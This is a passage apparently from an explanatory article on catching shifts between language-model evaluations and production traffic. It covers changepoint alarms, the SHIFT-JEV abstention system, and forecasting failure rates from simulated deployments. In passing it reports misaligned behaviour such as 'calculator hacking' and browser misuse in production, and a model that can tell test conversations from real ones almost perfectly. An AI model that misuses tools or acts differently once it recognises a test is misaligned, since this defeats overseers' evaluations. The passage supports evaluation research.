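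The alarm came earlier with a better judge. With the adjustable version, it came at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 as the judge and at step 509 with a 3-billion-parameter model. In an image-recognition test with increasingly noisy pictures, the failure rate passed the limit at step 600. The alarm came at about step 760 with the judge and step 800 without it. A method that used no human labels raised no alarm during the test.

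These savings are modest. The default settings allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delay. Failures that occur in a few of every thousand replies would also take far longer to detect than the large rise in this test. An operator could therefore use input alarms to decide when to grade more replies, and use the graded replies to decide whether the evaluation still holds.

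### What to do after an alarm

In SHIFT-JEV, a system by Saeed and colleagues, the model can respond to a detected shift by abstaining from risky decisions and by learning from labelled examples of the new traffic. The system calculates a risk score for each decision and abstains if the score is above a threshold. It chooses the threshold from labelled data, aiming for an error rate of at most 10% among the decisions it makes. It applies a stricter threshold to unfamiliar inputs and to all inputs after an alarm.

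The researchers ran 27 abstention tests per model, using nine shifted datasets and three training runs. They also tested updates on a sequence of new datasets.

| Part | Effect with Qwen3-0.6B | Effect with Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Learned risk score instead of the model's top probability | Tests above 10% errors fell from 15 to 5 | Fell from 5 to 3 |
| Stricter threshold for unfamiliar inputs | No change in the number of tests above 10% | No change |
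| Stricter threshold after an alarm, on general-knowledge questions | Streams above 10% errors fell from 98% to 44% | Fell from 100% to 84% |
| Replaying old examples during an update | Final accuracy 4.8 points higher | Not tested separately |
| Accepting an update only if it improves accuracy on new data | Final accuracy 1.2 points higher | Blocked an update that probably would have helped |

The alarm comparison also changed the risk score, so the stricter threshold may not explain all of the improvement. On one dataset, the share of streams with more than 10% errors instead rose from 20% to 38% with the smaller model. The full system also abstained often, answering only 33% of shifted inputs with the smaller model and 60% with the larger one. When the researchers lowered the error limit to 5%, it answered almost none.

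After all the updates, the smaller model reached 70.5% accuracy, compared with 66.3% to 68.1% for five other update methods. The larger model finished 0.4 to 1.4 points behind the same methods because 80 held-out items were too few to confirm a small improvement.

An earlier version of SHIFT-JEV updated the model only when it detected drift or lower accuracy. It skipped one dataset because the model was doing no worse there than before, although the newer version gained 17 to 26 points on held-out items there. A system that waits for an alarm can therefore miss worthwhile updates as well as failures.

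### A gap on the first day

If production traffic has differed from the evaluation prompts since the first request, there is no changepoint to detect, and the operator has to compare the two directly, as described in the first section.

A simple comparison is to count the topics in 1,000 evaluation prompts and in 1,000 prompts from launch day. An operator could also feed the evaluation prompts into the run-length recursion before the first live prompt. A difference between the two samples would then appear as a changepoint at the boundary between them. Because the operator knows where that boundary is, they could set the prior probability of a change there to 50% instead of using the usual small hazard.

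A better solution is to build the evaluation from production traffic. T-Tech did this with its benchmark of company requests. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI did it by taking conversations with an earlier model, removing everything after a randomly chosen user message, and having the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then counted failures in 20 categories. The researchers analyzed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases.

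They compared the forecasts with failure rates after release and with forecasts from OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused earlier models to misbehave. Thirteen failure rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulated deployment predicted the direction of the change for 12 of them, and the existing tests did so for 7. But for GPT-5.4, assuming that the previous model's failure rates would continue was about as accurate overall as the simulation. The simulation was more accurate mainly where rates had changed substantially.

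The researchers also separated errors caused by the inputs from errors caused by the test environment. In the comparison from the first section, where only the conversations differed, failure rates differed by a factor of at most about 2.5. The test environment caused larger errors. Calculator hacking, the browser misuse described in the first section, was 21 times as common in production as forecast, mostly because the test setup didn't reproduce production closely enough. An operator who finds a gap between evaluation and production scores should therefore check the tools and settings as well as the prompts.

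Older prompts gave worse forecasts. The average error was a factor of 1.75 with recent production conversations and 2.44 with WildChat conversations from 2023–24. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories closest to agentic work as in the others. A few extreme errors probably dominate that figure, since the average error across all the categories of misaligned behavior was a factor of 3.6. Even so, the gap is consistent with the problem with reweighting, because short chats contain few examples of long tasks with tools, and reweighting cannot add more.

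Recent traffic can go out of date too. Williams and colleagues found that failure rates typically varied more during one model's deployment than they changed from one model to the next. Some of this variation may come from updates to the model's standing instructions rather than from new inputs. Still, the finding suggests that an evaluation based on launch-week traffic may need to be replaced while the model is still deployed.

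Tests can also differ from production traffic in form. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations were tests, it labeled about 99% to 100% of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Obvious clues such as exam-style questions seemed to explain most of its answers. A classifier trained to estimate weights could use the same clues to separate tests from traffic perfectly, even when both cover the same subjects.

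Evaluations based on production conversations also have gaps. OpenAI's sample excluded business accounts, developer traffic and conversations with attachments, so its forecasts apply best to the remaining ChatGPT use. Conversations with an old model can't show how people will use a feature added later. Very rare failures need a different kind of test, because a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of one million.
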